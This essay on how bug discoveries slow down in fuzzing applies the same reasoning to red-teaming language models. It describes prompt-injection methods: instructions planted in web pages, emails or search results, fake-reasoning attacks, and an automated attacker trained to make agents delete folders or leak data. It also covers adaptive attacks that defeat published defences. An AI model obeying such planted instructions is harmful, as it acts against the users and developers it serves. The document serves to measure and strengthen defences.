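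How much harm the extra fuzzing removes depends on who would find the remaining bugs. In the example, each tenfold increase in fuzzing cuts the chance that a random input triggers a remaining bug by about 90%. If ordinary users run into bugs about as often as the fuzzer does, the remaining harm falls roughly in inverse proportion to effort, like the hyperbolic curve in the previous section. But an attacker can search for a rare bug and use it repeatedly. If every bug would do the same damage however rare it is, ten times the effort removes only one bug's worth of harm.

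If each tenfold increase in spending finds one more bug, the best budget grows in proportion to the harm each bug would do, faster than on either curve in the previous section. After spending *s* dollars, a developer finds bugs at a rate of 1/(*s* ln 10), or about 0.43/*s*, per dollar. If finding and fixing a bug prevents $1,000 of harm, the next dollar stops paying for itself once the developer has spent about $430. If it prevents $1 million of harm, the best budget is about $430,000, provided that there are still rarer bugs to find.

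### When finds slow down faster or more slowly

Finds don't have to slow down at exactly this rate. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of vulnerabilities found per week as

R = C · t^(−α)

where *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, *C* is the initial rate and α sets how steeply it falls. When α is 1, the total grows with the logarithm of time, which is Böhme and Falk's first law. When α is above 1, the total levels off. When α is below 1, the total keeps growing faster than a logarithm, although in reality it must stop when the software runs out of vulnerabilities.

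Lohn and Jackson use earlier experiments to estimate α at between 2 and 4 for black-box fuzzing and about 0.4 for a crowd of participants in a bug bounty programme. They estimate *C* at about 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the crowd. With α at 3, the fuzzer finds vulnerabilities faster at first, but the crowd becomes faster in the third week. After the first week, the fuzzer would find at most 43 more vulnerabilities, however long it ran. The crowd would find about 100 by the end of the first year and about 420 within ten years.

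Lohn and Jackson attribute the crowd's low α to creativity, meaning that its members can still find new kinds of vulnerability after the easy ones are gone. They conclude that more computing power is worth buying only while the machine is creative enough.

These figures are rough. The fuzzer's *C* comes from 18 days of fuzzing one program, FFmpeg, and assumes that distinct bugs made up the same share of its 400 crashes as of crashes in other software. The crowd's curve leaves out the first week of the programme, when reports often arrive in large numbers. The fuzzer's exponent also conflicts with Böhme and Falk's model, which gives an α of about 1 even for black-box fuzzers if bugs range evenly from common to very rare. A steeper decline means the program has relatively few rare bugs that the fuzzer could ever reach. A tester who borrows an exponent from another program or method could therefore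 be badly wrong about how much a longer search would find.

### A million sessions on changing software

Böhme and Falk fuzzed fixed versions of programs, but developers keep changing their code. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. A typical session lasted around ten minutes, and nearly all the projects had one a day.

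Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. By the 26th session, the share had fallen below 5%. It hardly fell after that, with a median of 2.19% over more than 2,000 further sessions. At that rate, a session finds a bug in a given project about once every six or seven weeks.

If the rate had kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, as we would expect from Böhme and Falk's law for unchanging software, only about 0.04% of projects would have had a find in the 1,000th session. The rate instead held steady at 2%, most likely because developers keep adding bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. The steady 2% is therefore little help in deciding how long to fuzz a version that no longer changes.

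Coverage followed a less clear pattern. The median across all projects rose fastest during the first 200 sessions and then rose steadily. Within individual projects, though, the median correlation between coverage and the number of sessions was almost zero. One reason is that programs grow. In the encryption library mbedtls, the fuzzers ran about the same number of lines throughout while the total increased, so the percentage covered fell. The median across projects may also have risen partly because only some projects had been in the service long enough to reach the later sessions.

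Changes in coverage were still a useful signal. Coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fell in 28%. It stayed exactly the same in 61% of the sessions that found nothing. Shirai and colleagues think large code changes explain many of the falls, and recommend longer sessions after such changes.

A long run without finds can also mean that the fuzzer has reached its limits. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL, and those two covered about 19% of GStreamer's code.

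Even full coverage would not have exposed some bugs. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without a crash, although the function fails whenever one field has the value 4,312. A bug in libxml2 occurs only with an input larger than two gigabytes, so a fuzzer with AFL's usual limit of one megabyte cannot find it, however many machines it runs on.

A new search can also find bugs after earlier searches have stopped finding them. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two related image-processing programs, had both been through extensive fuzzing and manual review, and one security researcher thought the trivial bugs in ImageMagick were gone. Gaynor reports in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours of adding each program, and eventually found more than 425. A flat discovery curve shows that one way of searching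 has stopped finding many new bugs. Testers have to estimate separately how many bugs remain.

### The challenge from parallel fuzzing

Zhou and colleagues argued that their experiments might cast doubt on Böhme and Falk's law. They built a system that runs AFL on many processor cores and immediately shares new seeds among them. It did better than a single core running for the same total time, and its advantage grew with the number of cores. They called this super-linear acceleration. One would expect such a system to do slightly worse than the single core, because coordination adds overhead.

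The final version of the paper, *UltraFuzz* (2020), reports a small effect. Across 16 programs, with ten runs of each, the system covered 1% less code than a single AFL core when both used eight core-hours, and 6% more when both used 128. The earlier version reported a 28% advantage at 128 core-hours, but it counted paths through the code instead of branches, used 12 programs and ran each test three times.

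The paper offers two main explanations. First, AFL gives a seed more attempts when one of its variants finds something new, and cores running in parallel give more of these extra attempts to promising seeds. Second, a single core can get stuck on an unproductive or slow seed, while in a parallel system the other cores keep running.

This result compares two ways of using the same amount of computing, whereas the first law describes what happens when one fuzzer gets more. The system's own results with more computing mostly agree with Böhme and Falk. On the font library FreeType, raising the budget sixteenfold, from 8 to 128 core-hours, increased the number of branches covered by 44%, from 10,368 to 14,923. On pdftotext, the same increase in budget raised coverage by about 1%. The plotting program gnuplot was an exception, with later doublings adding more branches than earlier ones, but its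 coverage still grew less than threefold.

The tests also used large programs and limited budgets so they would end before coverage flattened. *UltraFuzz* states that the acceleration probably does not last once the fuzzer has explored most of a program, which is when a tester has to decide whether to continue.

The result weakens one of Böhme and Falk's supporting claims. They described their simulated machines as a best case because real ones would lose time coordinating, yet a real parallel system can beat a single core with the same total computing time. The difference may matter more for bugs than for coverage. In the same experiments, the parallel system found 20 vulnerabilities and the single core found 10, mostly in gnuplot. A better fuzzer can therefore move the whole discovery curve upwards, but these results don't suggest that its finds will stop slowing down.

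Parallel fuzzers also need good coordination to get that benefit. In a preliminary test by Böhme and Falk, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their seeds gained little more from working in parallel than 32 black-box fuzzers did. In the UltraFuzz experiments, AFL's own parallel mode covered less code than a single core given the same total computing time.

### How testers set their budgets

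In practice, many testers fuzz for a fixed length of time. In the research and industry guidance that Shirai and colleagues review, the recommended minimum for a campaign on one version of a program is 24 hours in some sources and a week in others, with 30 days as the ideal. None of these rules of thumb accounts for how much damage a missed bug would do. In the invented program above, extending the campaign from about one day to 12 days finds one more bug, which could be well worth the extra time for a web browser but pointless for a game.

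Continuous fuzzing spreads the effort over the life of the software. The first sessions clear out bugs that have built up over years, and later ones mainly catch new mistakes. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz often found a bug within hours of the change that introduced it, before many users could be affected. Google also reported that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities.

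Few sources give costs in dollars. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Ounjai, 2023) notes that comparing fuzzers on Google's standard benchmark could take a research project centuries of processor time and tens of thousands of dollars. A company that only wants to test its own program can spend far less.

Testers with many programs also have to choose between fuzzing a few at length and fuzzing all of them briefly, which *Fuzzing at Scale* (Nikolić and Jain, 2024) calls deep and wide fuzzing. Diminishing returns favour wide fuzzing when the aim is to find as many bugs as possible. In the invented example, 116 days on one program finds 7.7 bugs. Dividing the same time among 100 such programs, about 28 hours each, finds 570 in total.

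Nikolić and Jain tested the wide approach on 5,467 programs from Ubuntu. They ran two fuzzers for three days each on a 30-core machine and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. That is less than one core-hour per bug, and about 24 core-minutes per program with each fuzzer if the time was divided equally. If Google's 25,000 machines ran continuously from December 2016 to 2020, they used around three machine-years for each of the 27,000 bugs they found. The bugs differ in severity, and Google was repeatedly testing software it had already fuzzed heavily, so the comparison doesn't show that Google was wasting money.

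OSS-Fuzz divides its time equally among the programs it tests. Nikolić and Jain instead gave more time to programs in which the fuzzer was still reaching new code, and this improved results by up to 30%. The gain was about as large as the difference between the best and worst fuzzers on Google's benchmark.

The wide approach can also work within a single product. Before fuzzing a function, a developer has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to that function. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (Kelly, Treude and Murray, 2019) compared handmade and automatically generated targets on one module of a company's software for connected vehicles, with ten hours of fuzzing for each method. A single handmade target, which took a developer an hour and a half to prepare, found an average of 4.8 bugs. The 66 generated targets found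 an average of 93.6, although each ran for only about nine minutes. Some of these may have been false alarms, because the generated targets could pass a function an array whose stated length was wrong. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the handmade target missed many easy bugs. Clark also found evidence in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* that human teams search more effectively when they go for breadth first.

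Counting bugs can make the wide approach look better than it is, because a bug in a program that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one in a web browser. Nikolić and Jain consider deep fuzzing worthwhile for a small set of critical components. If each tenfold increase in effort finds the same number of bugs in every program, a tester minimises the remaining harm by giving each program time in proportion to the damage one of its bugs would do. A component whose bugs are 50 times as damaging would then get 50 times as much fuzzing.

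## How fast finds dry up in language models

Researchers know much less about how new failures become rarer during a search in language models than in software, because attempts cost more and failures are harder to recognise and count. The most detailed account of a large search comes from OpenAI, whose automated attacker GPT-Red tricked an office vending machine.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

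OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injections, attacks that get a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play, training against several defending models that were learning to resist it. In each round, one defender got an ordinary task, such as a web search, and GPT-Red got a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder. GPT-Red could alter only one piece of material, such as a single search result, but it could try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earned a reward if the attack worked within the rules, and the defender earned one if it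 resisted and still completed its task. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

The run used about as much computing power as the reward-based training of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

Training explains only part of GPT-Red's lead over people in the test with hidden instructions (84% of scenarios against 13%). GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI built GPT-Red, did about as well as the people when it had to write each attack without trying it out, but much better when it could test drafts on the defender. OpenAI says people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

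Another test shows how a discovery curve depends on the attacker. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks, with three runs apiece. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.5's curve could have concluded that the agent had few failures left to find.

### What the fall to 0.05% shows

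OpenAI next used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The attack that plants fake reasoning, which had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, now worked less than 10% of the time. Either few failures of this kind remain, or GPT-Red can no longer find them.

GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This gave GPT-5.6 an advantage, because GPT-Red had no comparable training against it.

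Other tests of GPT-5.6 also found more failures. In a replica of the hidden-instruction test, GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. OpenAI had kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, along with several datasets and all of agentic coding. In tests on this withheld material, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 11% to just under 50%. Some of those apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, and OpenAI had chosen some of the attacks for their strength. Even so, the 0.05% figure clearly does not apply to prompt injections in general.

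The same average success rate can also reflect very different risks. A rate of 0.05% could mean that every attack works once in 2,000 tries, or that one attack in 2,000 works every time. An attacker who found the reliable one could keep using it.

Direct evidence shows that trained attackers narrow their search. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a small attacker that was rewarded only for success, and measured how much its attacks on the same request differed in meaning. After 12 updates to the attacker, its attacks kept 50% of their original diversity against a fixed defender and 89% against one that was also learning. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so rewarding only success encourages repetition. Tava ran each version only once, so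 the exact percentages are unreliable. But OpenAI saw the same problem in early experiments with a single defender, and trained GPT-Red against many defenders to counter it. OpenAI now judges GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse, based mostly on reading samples of them.

Near-zero failure rates often don't hold up against a new attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them. GPT-5.6 had at least been tested against a strong attacker that revised its attempts, whereas many of those defences had been tested only against fixed lists of attacks or weak searches.

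*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar gap between methods on a single model. Almost 47,000 attempts to disguise harmful requests with codes and stock templates produced 80 confirmed failures in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a rate of 0.17%. An automated attacker that revised its prompts after each response succeeded against the same model on 8.5% of 7,826 requests.

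The 0.05% figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but weak evidence about what another attacker would find. OpenAI could learn more by training a new attacker against GPT-5.6, preferably from a different starting model, and seeing whether it also rarely succeeds. OpenAI also has more to search, because GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content.

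### People against automated attackers

Nine months before OpenAI published its results, Nasr and colleagues found that people did better than an automated search. They compared the search with participants in an online competition on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

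That comparison was between hundreds of people and one run of one program. The best of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the crowd's advantage may therefore have come from trying many different approaches. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have helped the program too.

Whether automated or human attackers do better also depends on the task. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates on most challenges, particularly those that rewarded systematic exploration. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess found in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) that layered defences slow people down sharply. In their ten-day contest with 217 active players, about 98% solved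 the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the outcome of an attack depends on the capabilities of the attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, then tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods modelled on human red teaming, such as persuasion and gradual escalation, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

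The attacking models' average success rose almost linearly with their capability scores. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

For the typical target, the pattern fits

logit(success) = 1.73 · [logit(attacker) − logit(target)] − 0.79

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the attacker and target are represented by their test scores. Panfilov and colleagues use this to forecast how human red teamers will fare, assuming that a person would score 89.8%. The table applies their formula to four targets. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a tester spends one hour on each harmful request whether or not it succeeds.

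| Target's score | Predicted success | Tester hours per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 146 |

At $100 an hour, a success costs about $330 against a target that matches the tester and about $14,600 against the strongest target. Testing the strongest target could still be worth the money if each success led to a repair that prevented more than $14,600 of harm. But a developer that keeps the same budget for human testers from one model to the next should expect fewer successes, and the decline would not prove that the new model is safer.

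The forecast is least reliable for the most capable models, because near the top of the scale a small difference in score produces a large change in the predicted success rate. The attackers were also models, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry lessons from one goal to the next, which these attacks did not do. Specialised training can also help an attacker. GPT-Red, which was built from GPT-5.5, reliably breaks GPT-5.5. Even weaker attackers sometimes succeed. Franco used open models of about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on local machines, and the best method still succeeded on between 5% and 9% of requests against each of three leading Anthropic models.

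Human testers' time is probably best spent on what automated attackers do badly. Panfilov and colleagues note that people found several strategies that automated methods had not, such as spreading a request over many turns, and that these worked on many models once discovered. A tester who finds such a strategy can give it to an automated attacker to try thousands of variations. Counting successes per hour would undervalue that tester's work, because its benefit comes from finding a new type of failure.

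### Attack and defence compute

The capability study compares fixed models, while older work covers what happens when attackers and developers both use more computing power on the same model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied adversarial training, in which a developer searches for attacks that work, trains the model to resist them, and repeats. Most of its experiments used classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam) with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

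For a model of any given size, attackers had the advantage. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could restore its success rate with less than twice as much compute as before. But larger models gained more from adversarial training, so Howe and colleagues thought that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models kept growing.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses these data and supports part of that hope. On the spam task, larger models needed less defence compute, as a share of pretraining compute, to bring the attack success rate down to 10%. Training against a weak attack that appended random text did not reach that target at any model size, so spending more on repairs is of limited use if the search for failures is poor.

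Training models on strong attacks did not protect them against every attack either. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist text added at the end of a message. The larger classifiers also resisted it fairly well when it came slightly earlier, but none reliably resisted it at the start. Classifiers are a simpler case than chat models. Among the chat models Franco tested, the newest was the least robust, so a developer cannot count on each new model being harder to attack than the last.

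### New failure types per hour or dollar

Several studies show returns falling quickly within a single search. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated attacker limited to ten attempts per request got every harmful answer it sought from one small model and 96% from a model with 70 billion parameters. Doubling the limit to 20 added little for these two models, though more robust models took more attempts. In Franco's tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, just over half of the tree search's successes came at the first of three steps.

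These curves have to flatten because each counts goals from a fixed list, and the easy ones soon run out. They show how long to spend on one goal, but not how many types of failure exist that nobody has thought to look for.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) comes closer to a true discovery curve. It counts the distinct tasks on which an agent fails with simulated customers, against the number of tokens (word fragments) used. In the airline test, 32 failing tasks had turned up after 203,000 tokens and 40 after 903,000. The first 32 took about 6,300 tokens each and the next eight about 87,500 each, or 14 times as many. A version that branched off from existing conversations instead of always starting a new one reached 40 after 473,000 tokens. The count includes ordinary mistakes as well as harmful ones, and it too is limited by the number of tasks in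 the test.

Public competitions seem to show no slowdown. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with attempts. Participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5, and neither model became much harder to break as the contest went on.

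But a participant who found an attack that worked could use it again. One template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks that the researchers collected for a benchmark, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some curves became steeper when somebody discovered such a template. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attacks into 27 strategies, many of them already familiar. Attacks can therefore keep succeeding at a steady rate while participants discover almost nothing new. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, but a developer can't work out from those totals how many types of attack there were either.

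The prize money in Dziemian and colleagues' contest was $40,000, or about $4.60 per success and $1,500 per strategy. Neither figure includes staff or computing costs, and the second depends on how the researchers distinguished one strategy from another. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent just under 15 hours trying to get stereotyped answers from a model and succeeded 52 times, or about 3.5 times an hour, though many of those successes may have shared a cause.

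A developer could collect better figures from its own searches by recording when each new type of failure first appeared and how much it had spent by then. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* divides the number of weaknesses found by the time spent, and also tracks how many categories of threat the search has reached.

### How the search differs from fuzzing

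Checking a fuzzer's results costs almost nothing, because a program either crashes or doesn't. Crashes also help with checking when AI agents look for software flaws. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents submitted 3,486 inputs that failed to trigger the intended flaw, and most never caused a crash, so a program could reject them immediately. Judges of text disagree much more. Franco asked five leading models to judge the same 6,840 suspected failures, and the strictest confirmed 20% while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. When agents take actions, a program can check some of the results but not all. Dziemian and colleagues could use one to check whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, but needed a model to judge whether its reply concealed the attack. When a program can't check the result, each extra attempt also adds to the cost of judging.

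Counting distinct faults takes work even in software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had to match finds to known bugs by hand, because its automatic checker accepted some wrong bugs and rejected some that looked right. Still, two crashes that disappear with the same patch plainly share a cause. With language models, the boundaries between types of failure are partly a choice. Dziemian and colleagues had a model write more than 150,000 descriptions, grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then merged the clusters into 27 strategies using another model and their own reading. A discovery curve based on the 1,000 types would flatten much later than one based on the 27.

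Repairs also work differently in language models, because retraining a model can change its answers to unrelated requests. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but that of one-shot persuasion across all requests rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise but would not explain why the child-safety rate fell. These side effects can also help the developer. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, the model resisted more than half of the stronger attacks, which it had never seen. The number of failures found is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a round of repairs removes, and can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate it.

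An attack that works once on a language model may not work again, whereas an input that crashes a program will usually crash it every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time and a repair does nothing, three tries after the repair will still all fail one time in eight. Testers therefore need repeated attempts both to find a failure and to confirm that it has been fixed.

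An attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a machine. A machine that tests 1,000 inputs a second makes 3.6 million attempts an hour, while the people in the stereotyping study made about five or six. Their attempts were conversations averaging nearly seven turns, and most succeeded. Because of this difference, Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and machines by the number of attempts. Automated attacks also vary widely in how many queries they use. Nasr and colleagues' search usually needed fewer than 100 for its first success, while an older method uses 256,000 to optimise one short piece of text.

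### Which fuzzing results carry over

Finds also slow down in language models, at least when one method searches a fixed model for a fixed set of goals. Böhme and Falk's more exact law, that each new bug takes exponentially more effort, has much less support in language models. The airline results are compatible with that law but have too few points to test it. Research reviewed by Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreak success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and derived this from each request having its own success rate. That variation resembles the wide range of difficulty that Böhme and Falk inferred for software bugs, so a similar mechanism may cause both slowdowns even if the curves differ.

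Running many searches at once should also find known kinds of failure faster, though not in proportion to the number of searches. OpenAI found that an attacker who learned from each response did better than one who made the same number of separate attempts, so splitting a search into single tries wastes information. Very long searches are wasteful too, given how early Nasr and colleagues' program levelled off. With 800 queries, several independent runs of 100 or 200 are more promising than one long run.

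When new failures become rare, a developer should try a different kind of attacker before concluding that the model has few left, and should keep part of the budget for this. In ImageMagick, a new fuzzer found hundreds of security issues after older searches had slowed. The lesson applies even more strongly to models. GPT-Red kept making progress where GPT-5.5 stalled, and adaptive attacks broke defences that had looked almost perfect.

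OSS-Fuzz kept finding bugs at a steady rate because programmers kept changing the code. A new version of a model can change far more at once, and Fable 5.1 suggests that an attack that had nearly stopped working can work again. Each version therefore needs a new search, which should include the methods that found almost nothing last time.

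## Estimating the failures that have not been found

To decide when to stop searching, a developer needs to estimate what it has missed. Testers can use the search results to put an upper limit on how common the remaining failures could be, and sometimes to forecast them.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose testers pick 3,000 prompts at random from those that users will send, and the model answers every one without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, this would happen 74% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would happen only 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

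The same reasoning works for any number of attempts. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts produce no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows a million failures in a billion queries, and people send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion would take three billion attempts without a failure.

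The limit also depends on how many of the failures the judge recognises. If the judge misses half of them, 3,000 clean results rule out only failure rates above 0.2%. The limit applies to the average rate over all prompts, so a prompt that only one user in a million would think of could still fail every time.

### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

Testers can use the failures a search has found to estimate the chance that the next attempt will show a new type of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies it to software testing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. If 12 failure types have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new type is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

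To see why, suppose that any one of the 1,000 attempts had come last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had produced that type. This is true of 12 attempts, so 12 of the 1,000 possible last attempts would have revealed a new type.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent attempts. According to that paper, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

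1/n + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / n )

of the true value. For 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points, which is useless when the estimate is 1.2%. The guarantee has to hold however the types are distributed, and the usual error is far smaller, probably around half a percentage point here. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million attempts, which a fuzzer can make in hours and human testers never could.

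A standard estimate of the number of failure types still hidden is f1²/(2·f2), where f1 is the number of types seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. If six types have turned up twice in the example, about 144/12 = 12 types are still hidden, and another 1,000 attempts should reveal seven or eight of them. A developer can multiply those seven or eight by the harm each type would do and compare the result with the cost of the attempts, as the economic stopping condition requires. It is safer to treat 12 as a minimum, because these counts don't reflect extremely rare types.

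### Counting species of program behaviour

Marcel Böhme, one of the researchers behind the laws of diminishing returns in fuzzing, took these formulas from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest use the number of species they have caught only once or twice to estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input to a program as an insect and each way the program can behave as a species.

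One researcher ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and the library never crashed. With no crashes to count, he counted distinct paths through the code. A new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of crash.

After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million. After 24 hours, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. By then AFL had covered an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, up from 78% at 12 hours.

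The time since the last discovery would have misled a tester who relied on it alone. At 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, it had gone only 31 seconds, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer.

For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a stricter limit. If the inputs were independent, 124.8 million of them without a crash would put the chance of a crash below about 1 in 40 million, some 30 times lower than the estimate for new paths. Counting paths is more useful for showing whether the fuzzer is still exploring. A red team that has found no failures could similarly count the different ways a model responds, such as the tools it calls or the reasons it gives for refusing.

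Good-Turing estimates go wrong when one attempt reveals many types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th run of a program reaches a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs did, so their estimate is 3%. In tests on eight programs, a tester who used the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used theirs.

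The same correction matters for AI agents, because a single long run can go wrong in several ways. If all 12 types in the earlier example came from one run, the estimate should be 0.1% instead of 1.2%. The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide failures into types, since narrower types are more likely to turn up only once.

### What the estimates leave out

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience. Böhme wanted to replace their judgement with an estimate and a threshold, and set out what the estimate would cover.

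The estimate covers only failures that the checker can recognise and the searcher can produce. A fuzzer can trigger a flaw that gives an attacker extra privileges without any sign that something is wrong. If a phone app fails when the battery is low and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, no number of inputs will reveal the problem or make the estimate account for it. A red team that only types text will not find attacks hidden in images. A legal limit on residual risk would have the same gap unless it also specified which searchers and checkers to use.

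### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate treat each attempt as either producing a failure or not. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is how often it would produce a given failure. They use these probabilities to forecast how often the worst prompt in a much larger set would produce that failure.

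The method has four steps:

1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts of the kind expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest. The worst prompt in a set of 100,000 should have a score that about one prompt in 100,000 exceeds, so S is 1/100,000.

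The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods from records of smaller ones. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. That factor is two-thirds in the invented example below. The developer measures the first two rows with 1,000 prompts and forecasts the rest.

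| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failure. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

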